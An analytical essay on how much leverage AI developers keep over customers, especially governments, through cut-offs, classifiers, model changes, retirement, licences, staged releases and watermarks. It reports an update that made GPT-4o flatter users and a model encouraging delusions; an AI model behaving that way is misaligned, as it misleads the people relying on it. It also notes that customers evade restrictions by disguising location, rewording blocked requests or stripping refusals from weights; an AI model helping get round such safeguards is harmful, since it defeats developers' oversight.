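The unit apparently didn't wait for the result. The Guardian later wrote, in a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit seemed to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. JNS, a news agency, repeated this account but relied on The Guardian for it. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military had responded to the newspaper. Smith gave no figure for lost revenue, and Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products, including for military purposes.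 If The Guardian's sources are right, the cut-off enforced Microsoft's terms but interrupted little of the surveillance.

Anthropic excluded Chinese-controlled companies because of their ownership, without having to catch them in a forbidden use. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which Anthropic published on 4 September, barred organisations more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in places where it does not offer Claude, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies might use Claude's answers to train rival models. The Decoder reported that the rule took effect immediately and also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic did not state in the announcement how much revenue it would lose.

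Two months later Trae, a coding app backed by ByteDance, complied by dropping Claude and said it would rely on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025). Some companies kept using Claude. A Financial Times investigation, summarised by The Free Press Journal in July 2026, found that Ant had given employees Claude accounts through its Singapore entity and that ByteDance had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Other companies had used foreign subsidiaries to access Claude on Microsoft's cloud.

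Anthropic responded with closer detection, including checks on the time zones of users' computers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*, Alibaba barred its staff from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after reports that it contained hidden code that could flag users in China. An Anthropic employee described the code as an experiment to stop account abuse. Anthropic's rule already excluded Alibaba, so Alibaba's ban helped Anthropic enforce it. But customers that Anthropic wants to keep may also dislike software that reports on them.

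Anthropic exerted little leverage by excluding Chinese companies, since they could avoid the exclusion only by changing their owners. It partly succeeded in denying them a tool, but gave them no reason to use it differently.

OpenAI's own investigations led to its bans of 8 October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes the Russian campaign and a separate Iranian one. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators disguised their location, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also claimed to have sent a forgery in May, so the campaign had apparently been running for more than four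 months when OpenAI announced the bans.

Closing a few accounts probably cost OpenAI almost no revenue, and it may not have hurt the operators much either. The Russians ran a front called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they worked for, did much of the center's published research themselves. They could keep doing this without ChatGPT. Publicity probably did more damage than the bans, because a front is of little use once people know who is behind it.

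It is too early to know what these operators did next, but an earlier case is discouraging. OpenAI exposed a Russian operation in October 2024 and a year later again had to ban accounts linked to it. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) adds that the group was also using other firms' AI tools to make videos.

On 28 August 2026, two weeks after Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not trust the new owner because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and because Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. It did not accuse Cursor of misuse. OpenAI gave the maximum notice in the contract, 76 days, and said it would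 withhold future models from Cursor during that period.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) judged OpenAI's leverage "thinner than it looks", because Cursor's new owner had a leading AI model of its own. Musk wrote on X that he "couldn't care less". But Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline in November and that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, just after SpaceX had renamed Cursor as Grok Build. OpenAI said the deal brought stronger protections on the use of its models and their answers. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirms that the deal reversed the August plan.

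The threatened cut-off never took effect. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the user seems to have accepted new conditions to keep the service, which suggests that OpenAI had some leverage. It is hard to say how much, because the companies have not published the terms and because settling also gave OpenAI back a popular way of reaching programmers. Musk had professed indifference, but his company did not act that way.

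### Termination as a threat

A developer can cut off access quickly once it decides to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US government directive led Anthropic to disable both models in June 2026, ending access for every customer. Other customers can also see when a developer terminates access, so they learn that it acts on its warnings.

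Contracts can make cutting off an account much slower by requiring notice. If a ministry needs 120 days to move to another model and the developer has to give 76 days' notice, the ministry faces 44 days without service. If it needs only 60 days, it loses no service and only has to pay for the move. Notice protects people who have done nothing wrong, including the programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor under a contract they had never seen, but it also gives an offender time to prepare. The Next Web points out that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who want to leave a supplier, but not customers whose supplier leaves them.

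Termination is also a blunt measure. If the ministry uses one account for benefit claims and for its list of protesters, closing the account stops both. The minister can blame a foreign or unelected company for unpaid benefits. The developer loses the whole contract and perhaps the confidence of other governments, which makes its threat to close the account hard to believe.

A smaller penalty can therefore deter more than a larger one if it seems more likely to be imposed. Suppose the ministry values its list at *G* = 10. It would lose 100 if the developer terminated the contract, but it puts the chance of that at 5%, so *pL* is 5 and it goes ahead. If the developer instead threatens to close one department's account, the ministry might lose 20 and put the chance at 60%. *pL* is then 12, and the ministry has a reason to stop. The table compares the main options.

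| Measure | What the user loses | What it costs the developer | How the user can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | One answer | Very little | Reword or split the task |
| Throttling | Speed and volume | Some revenue | Do the most important work first, or use more accounts |
| Closing one account or service | The tool for one kind of work | Part of the contract | Move that work elsewhere |
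| Withholding the next model | Future improvements | Sales of the new model | Keep the old model or buy a rival's |
| Suspension | Everything, for a time | Revenue and goodwill | Wait, negotiate or use a rival |
| Termination | Everything, permanently | The whole contract | Replace the supplier |

Microsoft chose one of the narrower measures when it disabled specified subscriptions and kept the ministry as a customer, so it could still threaten to withdraw more. But the unit could move its recordings without giving up anything else it bought from Microsoft. OpenAI combined two measures against Cursor, withholding its newest models during the notice period for the old ones.

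A developer also gives up most of its leverage over a user when it cuts that user off. The user has to find another supplier, connect its software and retrain its staff, and after that a second cut-off would hurt much less than the first. Trae had three other suppliers after it dropped Claude, so even if Anthropic let it return, Trae could leave again quite easily.

### When the right to terminate exists only on paper

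Almost every contract allows termination for a serious breach. The developer can make little use of that clause if it has no way to learn of a breach, for example because it keeps no records and its flags go only to the customer. Journalists may uncover the breach instead, as they did for Microsoft, but this is less likely where the ruler has jailed them. The clause is also weaker if the customer decides what counts as a breach, or if the developer has to keep serving the customer until a court has ruled.

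An assessor should compare the notice period with the time the user would need to switch. If the notice is longer, the user can switch before the cut-off and loses little more than the cost of moving. If an entire government shares one account, the developer can only cut off all of it at once, and probably won't. Separate accounts for each department and purpose, agreed at the start, would let the developer cut off only some of them.

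A developer's own needs may be a better guide to whom it cuts off than its published principles. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, notes that Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI moved to buy it, but kept serving Cursor after SpaceX moved to buy that company. IDC's plausible explanation is that Anthropic wanted access to SpaceX's computing power. A developer may be equally lenient with a government that supplies it with chips, electricity, permits or a large share of its income.

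A developer's past cut-offs are good evidence that it would cut off a particular user only if the earlier users were similar. A developer that has banned a thousand fraudsters and a few foreign propagandists has shown that it can close accounts when losing them costs it nothing. If it has never suspended a large paying customer, and nobody at the company can say who would decide whether to suspend a government, such customers have little reason to fear the clause that lets it cut them off.

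## Changing, replacing and retiring a model

A developer can change the hosted model a customer uses without cutting the customer off. It can make the model refuse some kinds of request, send those requests to a weaker model, or retire a version and offer another in its place. Some of these changes take effect within a day, and the developer may not tell the customer. The developer can influence someone who holds a static copy only by deciding what the next version will do and who may have it, which is much slower.

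### How a model can change under the same name

Customers name a model in every request their software sends, but the developer decides which model that name refers to. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its changelog, but customers couldn't tell from the responses that the model had changed.

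A developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions it puts in front of the user's text, without changing the weights. In August 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted a passage that Anthropic had written for Claude about the suspension of Fable 5 that June. Claude's training data ended before the suspension, so this notice was its only source of information about the event. The notice included an instruction to confirm the facts if asked. Such changes can go wrong. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

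Developers can also change a service without retraining the model by adding a classifier, making an existing one stricter, or having it send suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them. They also change their chips and software to save money or time, which can unintentionally affect answers. According to Facchini, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that such changes happen a few times a year.

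### What a customer can detect

Many developers offer pinned versions, names that are supposed to refer permanently to one fixed model. Pinning protects customers from an unannounced replacement, but the model's behavior can still change. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, though Facchini found that the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that during the study, a pinned Claude model began refusing two veterinary questions and went from reasoning before answering in 59% of trials to doing so in all of them.

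Customers can check for changes themselves. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs return the highest of these along with the answer. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. The probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only large jumps. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes. Monitoring one endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

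Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models hosted by other companies. None was at OpenAI, where the researchers tracked 19 endpoints. A ministry that rents an open-weight model from such a host therefore doesn't have a static copy, because the host controls the model in place of the developer. When the researchers asked about some of the changes, two hosts declined to give details and two companies didn't answer.

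The method needs probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, returned. For the rest, a customer can compare large samples of text from different dates, as *You've Changed* (2025) proposes. Neither method identifies the cause of a change. Sending the letter "x" would also probably miss a new safeguard that acts only on certain questions, such as those about phone locations.

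To find out whether an update has made a model worse at its tasks, a customer needs regression tests, in which it repeatedly runs a fixed set of those tasks and compares the results. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that customers should treat a model like any other software component and test each update before adopting it. Suppose a ministry keeps 500 old benefit claims whose correct outcomes it knows, and the model gets 10 of them wrong. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 5%, the ministry should see about 25 errors, far more than chance would explain. But if the update affects only one claim in a thousand, there is about a 61% chance that it will affect none of the 500 test claims.

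To test a change before adopting it, a customer also needs a choice about whether to adopt it. If the developer changes a classifier for everyone overnight, the customer can test the new version only after it has taken effect.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known study, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to work out step by step whether a number is prime. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to 4, because the June version left out the requested reasoning and answered only yes or no.

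Many people concluded from a study that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing ability. A model acquires most of its abilities in its long and expensive initial training, and the cheaper training that follows affects whether it displays them. The critique also found that an early version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "composite" would score zero without having become worse at arithmetic.

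Chen and colleagues' later figures, which include composite numbers, partly support this. The June version called almost every number composite, which gives about 50% accuracy on an even mix of primes and composites. But the critics thought the March version had also been guessing, and its 84% accuracy is hard to reconcile with that. Their general distinction between behaviour and ability still holds, though they accept that a change in behaviour can break a customer's software just as badly as a loss of ability. The distinction also matters for leverage, because if a developer has suppressed an ability without removing it, the holder of a static copy may be able to restore it by further training, while the user of a hosted model can usually only try different wording.

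Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI offered separately, whereas Facchini tested one pinned version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. Each time, the model received the same 5,400 requests to decide how much to invest in a start-up, with the founder's name and university varying between requests. Founders who had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received 0.47 standard deviations more money in 2025 and 0.37 more in 2026. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 in 2025 and none in 2026.

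A joint test of nine such differences found that the pattern had changed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005), although no single difference passed the strictest test. A repeat five weeks later gave almost the same university gap, 0.38, so the change over the year is less likely to be ordinary fluctuation. Facchini can't say whether OpenAI changed the model or only how it ran the model, and the 2025 data don't include the server's record of which model had answered.

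The model behind a name that is meant to follow the newest version can change much more. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) examined the name through which OpenAI offers programmers ChatGPT's version of GPT-5. In August 2025 the model under that name produced about ten times as much flattery, encouragement of delusions and similar behaviour as helpful resistance. Two months later the proportions had reversed. This was an improvement, but a ministry that tested the model in August would have known very little about the one it was using in October.

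### GPT-4o's update, return and retirement

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, without changing the model's name. The update unintentionally made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. By OpenAI's account, it altered the system prompt two days later to limit the damage, began restoring the earlier version the next day, and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI had given too much weight to short-term user feedback in training the update.

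In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for them. Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026) says these customers preferred GPT-4o's conversational warmth. They had some leverage because they could cancel their subscriptions. The dispute shows that a developer may find it hard to retire a model that people are attached to.

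OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, and this time the retirement lasted. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse, only 0.1% of daily users still chose the model by then. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said that business customers could keep using it inside their own customised assistants until 3 April and that it would remain available through the API. An October thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum gave 14 January 2027 as the API shutdown date and included a complaint that OpenAI had not given the required notice. OpenAI made the retirement much easier for itself by waiting until most people had moved to newer models, but a retirement that hurts few people also puts little pressure on users.

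### Fable 5's changing safeguards

Anthropic changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times in its first two months without renaming the model. When the model launched on 9 June 2026, one safeguard made its answers about building powerful AI systems worse, without any notice to the user. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

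After a government order took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with a new classifier for requests about hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier stops the technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also catch more harmless requests during routine programming. Facchini's review of Anthropic's documents confirms that the model's weights had not changed. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users still complained about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding, though these were impressions and not measurements.

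On 7 August Anthropic loosened a different safeguard, a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Professional work on viruses, poisons and molecule design remained blocked.

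If a ministry used a model to compile lists of protesters, Anthropic could visibly block it or secretly give it worse answers. The ministry would learn from a visible block what it had to stop doing to get better service, so the block could influence its conduct. Secretly giving worse answers might spoil the list, but it couldn't persuade the ministry to abandon it, because the ministry wouldn't know that anyone objected. It would also give every other government a reason to distrust the model's answers on any subject.

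### Notice before retirement

When a developer deprecates a model, it announces a date after which it will stop serving the model. The table gives the minimum notice that four developers state for their general models and a recent example of the notice each gave.

| Developer | Stated minimum | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Google | None for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months |
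| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |

OpenAI promises only three months' notice for specialised variants and reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Facchini found no explanation for the short notice on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI lists as a general model. Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date after releasing the next stable version, and stops accepting new users a month before that date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that every retirement it has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas customers of Claude 2 had six months. According to the same page, Amazon sets its own dates for the Claude models on Bedrock, so a ministry that uses Claude there has to follow Amazon's schedule.

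The developers promise these periods in documentation that they can edit. Facchini reviewed the terms of all four developers and one hosting company, and found no contract that guarantees a stable model or a fixed period of notice before a retirement. A government with a negotiated contract may have better terms, so an assessor should check.

Retirement on 60 days' notice can be expensive for a government that needs many months to test and approve a new model. But ordinary retirement gives the developer almost no leverage, because it affects customers whether or not they follow the developer's terms. It therefore adds nothing to *p* in the inequality *pL* > *G*. To gain leverage, the developer would have to treat customers differently, for example by keeping the old model available longer for those that follow its terms.

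Anthropic could do this because it keeps the weights of retired models. It has committed to preserving them in the long term, for as long as the company exists according to Facchini, and hopes to make past models publicly available again one day. It could do so by hosting the models again, without releasing their weights. Because retirement is reversible, Anthropic can offer to bring back an old model as well as threaten to withdraw it. Keeping the weights also means that they could still be stolen after a model is retired.

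### The slow measure against a static copy

Nothing in the last few pages can happen to a static copy unless its holder allows it. Its answers on the ministry's 500 test claims will be as good next year as they are today. But the world around it changes, and the developer decides what goes into the next version and whether the holder may have it. (That influence over future versions of Claude figured in a US appeals court's ruling on Anthropic in September 2026.)

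The faster the best models improve, the faster the copy falls behind. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. The half-hour figure is already out of date, but the rate still works as an illustration. If the length of task the best model can handle grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years it will be *g*^*t* times what the frozen copy can handle. With *g* = 3, the ratio is about 1.7 after six months, 3 after one year and 9 after two.

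New models come out often. Judging by the dates in Anthropic's list, the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and five newer Opus models between February and September 2026. A ministry that had received a copy of Opus 4.5 and then lost Anthropic's goodwill would already be five releases behind, though the number of releases doesn't measure how much the models improved.

The gap stops growing eventually if the holder can switch to another developer's models. If it can download a rival's open-weight model that is always six months behind the best, the first developer can deny it at most six months of progress. The ratio then never rises above 1.7, however long the first developer withholds its own models.

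These measures work over very different periods:

| Measure | Time until the user feels it | What the user can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Hours, unless the contract requires notice | Very little |
| New instructions, classifier or routing | A day to a few weeks | Reword requests or complain |
| Retirement | Two to six months | Test and adopt another model |
| Withheld successor | A year or more | Improve the copy or find a newer model |

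Which of these measures matter depends on the ruler's timetable. The prospect of having an outdated model in two years won't deter someone who plans to seize power within three months. It matters more to an established government that expects to be in office for a decade and worries about falling behind its neighbours. Even that government may reasonably expect the company, its owners or its policies to change before the loss becomes serious.

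### When an old model is good enough

A developer could train the next version to refuse to compile lists of protesters and then offer it to the ministry. The ministry would notice the refusals in its usual tests and decide whether the other improvements were worth the loss. If they weren't, it would keep the old copy. It could also use the new model for benefit claims and the old one for the lists. A hosted customer can do this only until the old version's retirement date, but the holder of a static copy has no such deadline.

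The holder can also improve the copy by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. Fine-tuning might therefore add more ability than the critics of Chen and colleagues would expect. They would expect it to change the copy's behaviour more than its underlying ability, which was a sensible view in 2023. A government with good engineers might narrow the gap with a leading developer by more than that view suggests, particularly on a specific task for which it has plenty of data, but it would probably not keep up on every task.

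A user may not need a better model for some tasks. Anthropic investigated the hacking demonstration that had led to Fable 5's suspension and found that every model it tested could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. A better model therefore brought no advantage on that task, though this was a single demonstration and Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

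Much surveillance and policing probably doesn't become harder when a developer releases a better model. If a copy of a model can match phone locations to a register of names this year, it can do it in five years, as long as the hardware works and the records keep the same format. But a copy can become less useful, even though its abilities stay the same, when the user has an opponent who is improving. A copy that protects a ministry's network, for example, has to deal with attackers who may be using newer models. Withholding the next version therefore affects a government's cyber-defence more than its routine surveillance of its own citizens.

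## What control remains after weights are released or leaked

After a developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, some of the developer's means of control disappear and others pass to whoever runs the copies. The developer still controls the next version, and may still have a licence to enforce or a way to recognise its model in other people's products. Most of these remaining controls work much better against a cloud company than against a government.

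### What publication does to each lever

When somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses control only "with respect to that copy", as Toh and Jain put it. The developer usually continues to serve the same model from its own machines, where it keeps control over its own customers. Many other people use the model through a company that hosts it, and that company can exercise most of the control the developer has lost.

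| Lever | What the developer still has | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Its own hosted customers only | Hosting companies |
| Usage review | Its own hosted traffic only | Hosting companies, for their customers |
| Classifiers | It can supply one | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to use it |
| Throttling | Its own hosted customers only | Hosting companies |
| Cut-off | Its own hosted customers only | Hosting companies |
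| Changing the model | It can publish a new version | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to adopt it |
| Retirement | It can stop hosting the model | Nobody, while any copy survives |
| Withholding the next model | Yes, but from everyone at once | Nobody |

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals that training built into the model.

A developer that normally publishes its weights can withhold its next model, but it cannot withhold it from only one user. If Moonshot AI puts the successor to Kimi K3 on a public website, it cannot stop a particular ministry from downloading it. To punish that ministry, Moonshot would have to keep the new weights from everyone, including the users it hopes to win.

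Publication also weakens a developer's hold on customers who never download the weights. Moonshot first offered K3 in mid-July 2026, only through its own service, and released the weights on 27 July. Willison noted that the gateway OpenRouter was offering K3 from seven providers that night, most at Moonshot's own prices. If Moonshot had cut off a ministry that morning, the ministry could have been using the same model again by midnight after changing an address and a key in its software. In the inequality *pL* > *G*, *L* had fallen almost to zero, even though the ministry had no copy of the weights and Moonshot still controlled its own servers.

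Outlook Business, an Indian magazine, cites analysts who expect few users to run K3 on their own machines because of the cost. Everyone else will in practice depend on hosting companies, so a developer that wants to influence how people use its published model has to work through those companies. A ministry that can afford a few sets of data-centre chips can run the model itself.

### Licences and who obeys them

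Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at institutes of the Chinese army, had used an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta called the use unauthorised. Reuters had found it in a paper the researchers published, and if they had kept the work secret, Meta would not have known to object. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the case in arguing that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal restrictions attached to them.

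Within days of the report, Meta changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. The change had no effect on ChatBIT, which Meta had no technical means of controlling. The dispute has since lost most of its practical importance because Chinese companies now publish models far stronger than that early Llama, so the Chinese army has little need of Meta's.

It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer produces automatically. If it does not, a developer's licence may bind only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a friend may have agreed to nothing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that the original restrictions don't reliably carry over when people modify a model and upload the result. Staff of Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights,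 helped to write the framework, which makes this admission more persuasive.

A company with lawyers, investors and assets has more reason to respect a licence. In March 2026, reports emerged that the coding tool Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The K2.5 licence required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display "Kimi K2.5" prominently. Moonshot's public reply, which Willison reproduces, congratulated Cursor and said Cursor used the model through a hosting company under an "authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot didn't say whether the display rule applied, but there was a commercial arrangement, whereas Meta had none with the builders of ChatBIT.

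Moonshot asked for much more when it released K3. The new licence requires a business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) cites an August Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what the three companies would earn from K3. At Moonshot's list price of $15 per million output tokens, that would be up to $4.50. The talks were then at an early stage, but Outlook Business says smaller platforms have reportedly signed agreements of this kind.

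Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, also from August, screens hosts instead of charging them. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the text follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, with one added condition. A company that sells access to the model and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, so it could ask how a host identifies its customers or only how the host protects its servers. The revenue threshold is 500 times Moonshot's, and the condition exempts companies that build the model into their own products or only pass requests to another host. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, sees such clauses as part of a wider trend in which "open source" means open only until the user reaches a large scale.

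Neither clause does much to restrain a government. A ministry that runs K3 or GLM-5.3 for its own officials isn't selling access, so it needs no agreement or review. A ministry that rents the model from Amazon might be affected, because Moonshot or Z.ai could make Amazon promise to refuse certain customers. But the ministry could move to a smaller host, which Z.ai's clause would not cover, or buy its own chips. These licences therefore give a developer some leverage over very large companies, but over a government only if it depends on one of those companies.

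### Controlling the release itself

Because a developer can do so little after a release, its strongest remaining control is over what it releases, to whom and when.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating, and in July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for general use. A gated download like this gives the developer a list of the people who received the file, which may help it find out who leaked it, but gives it no control over anyone they pass the file to. Approving more researchers makes the release more useful to science but also increases the risk of a leak.

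In a staged release, the developer opens a model to larger and larger groups and publishes the weights last. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Cornelißen (2026, *GLM-5.3*), it did so because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. By Z.ai's own count, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting such flaws, within the shorter of two time budgets. Its predecessor had completed 29. Tse and colleagues write that selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through the API, and the weights came last.

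The delay let the partners look for faults while Z.ai could still correct them for everyone. But Z.ai had said at the outset that the delay would last two weeks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The weights did appear in the last week of August (25 August according to noze, 28 August according to Cornelißen). Because Z.ai had already announced the end date, the safety review was unlikely to stop the release, although Z.ai could presumably have extended it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

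By 2 September, according to noze, GLM-5.3 had about 94,000 downloads and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had about 441,000. Other people had already uploaded compressed versions that need less memory, and one set of these had about 75,000 downloads. These counts show how quickly a recall becomes hopeless, although they don't measure how many people hold a copy, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and a single download can supply a whole government.

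During a staged release, the developer briefly has as much control as a host, but everyone knows when that will end. When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, it promised to release the weights by 27 July. If it had threatened to cut off a customer on launch day, that customer would have faced at most eleven days without the model, provided Moonshot kept its promise.

A developer can also leave dangerous abilities out of a model. Tse and colleagues consider filtering hazardous material from training data one of the most durable defences, because users cannot reactivate an ability the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Filtering suits specialised knowledge, such as how to produce a particular pathogen. It would not stop a ministry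 from compiling a list of protesters, which only requires a model to match one table to another and follow instructions. A model that couldn't do this would also be useless to the benefits office.

Besides removing harmful versions of a model, the websites that distribute weights could check who is downloading them, as Tse and colleagues suggest. Such checks might slow a criminal, but a government needs to get past them only once for each version. If Hugging Face refuses a download, the government can try ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China.

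### Marks that identify a copy

Developers can mark a model, sometimes in its weights, so that they can recognise it later. For example, a developer can train a model to give a strange, fixed answer to a secret question. If a service that supposedly runs somebody else's model gives the same answer, it is probably running a copy.

Other marks are in the text a model writes. In a scheme that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two groups before each choice, and slightly favours one group. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If the groups are equal in size, 200 tokens of ordinary text will contain about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less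 than once in 50,000 texts.

The host of a model can run watermarking software on every answer, but someone who has downloaded a copy can leave it out. Researchers are trying to build text watermarks into the weights instead. Tse and colleagues say that holders can remove these by modifying the model, but still think watermarks are worth having because removing them takes some effort and they can help investigators trace a misused model to its source.

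Even a mark that nobody could remove would be of limited use against a government, because the developer can't check for it without seeing the copy or something it wrote. The ministry keeps its list of protesters internal, and outsiders can't query its model. If an official leaks the list and the mark proves which model wrote it, the developer still can't punish the violation. In the inequality, marks can raise the chance of detection, which is part of *p*, but they don't increase *L*. Marks are more useful against a company that openly sells a copied model, since the developer can test the product and take the results to court.

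### Stolen and leaked copies

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model named "miqu" on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer. The copy was watermarked. Mistral made little effort to suppress it, and Mensch suggested on the model's page that the poster might credit the company.

The LLaMA leak also began with someone the developer had trusted with the file. Both leaks had the same result as an ordinary release, except that the files had no licence. The files were on public websites, so hobbyists could improve them and the developers could at least examine what was circulating.

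If a thief keeps the weights secret, there may be only one holder, so fewer people can misuse the model, but nobody outside can study the copy and warn of its faults. The thief gets no updates, documentation or technical support from the developer, and may have to write its own software to run an unfamiliar design. The need for secrecy also limits how widely it can use the model. An intelligence service could restrict access to a hundred trusted analysts, but a government that gave the model to 50,000 officials would find the theft much harder to hide.

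Concealment matters most for leverage because the developer may not know that its threat to cut off access no longer works. A government that has secretly stolen a model could keep paying for the hosted version, partly for convenience and partly as cover. It would seem to be a large customer that needed the developer, and the developer would find out otherwise only when it cut off access and the government carried on working.

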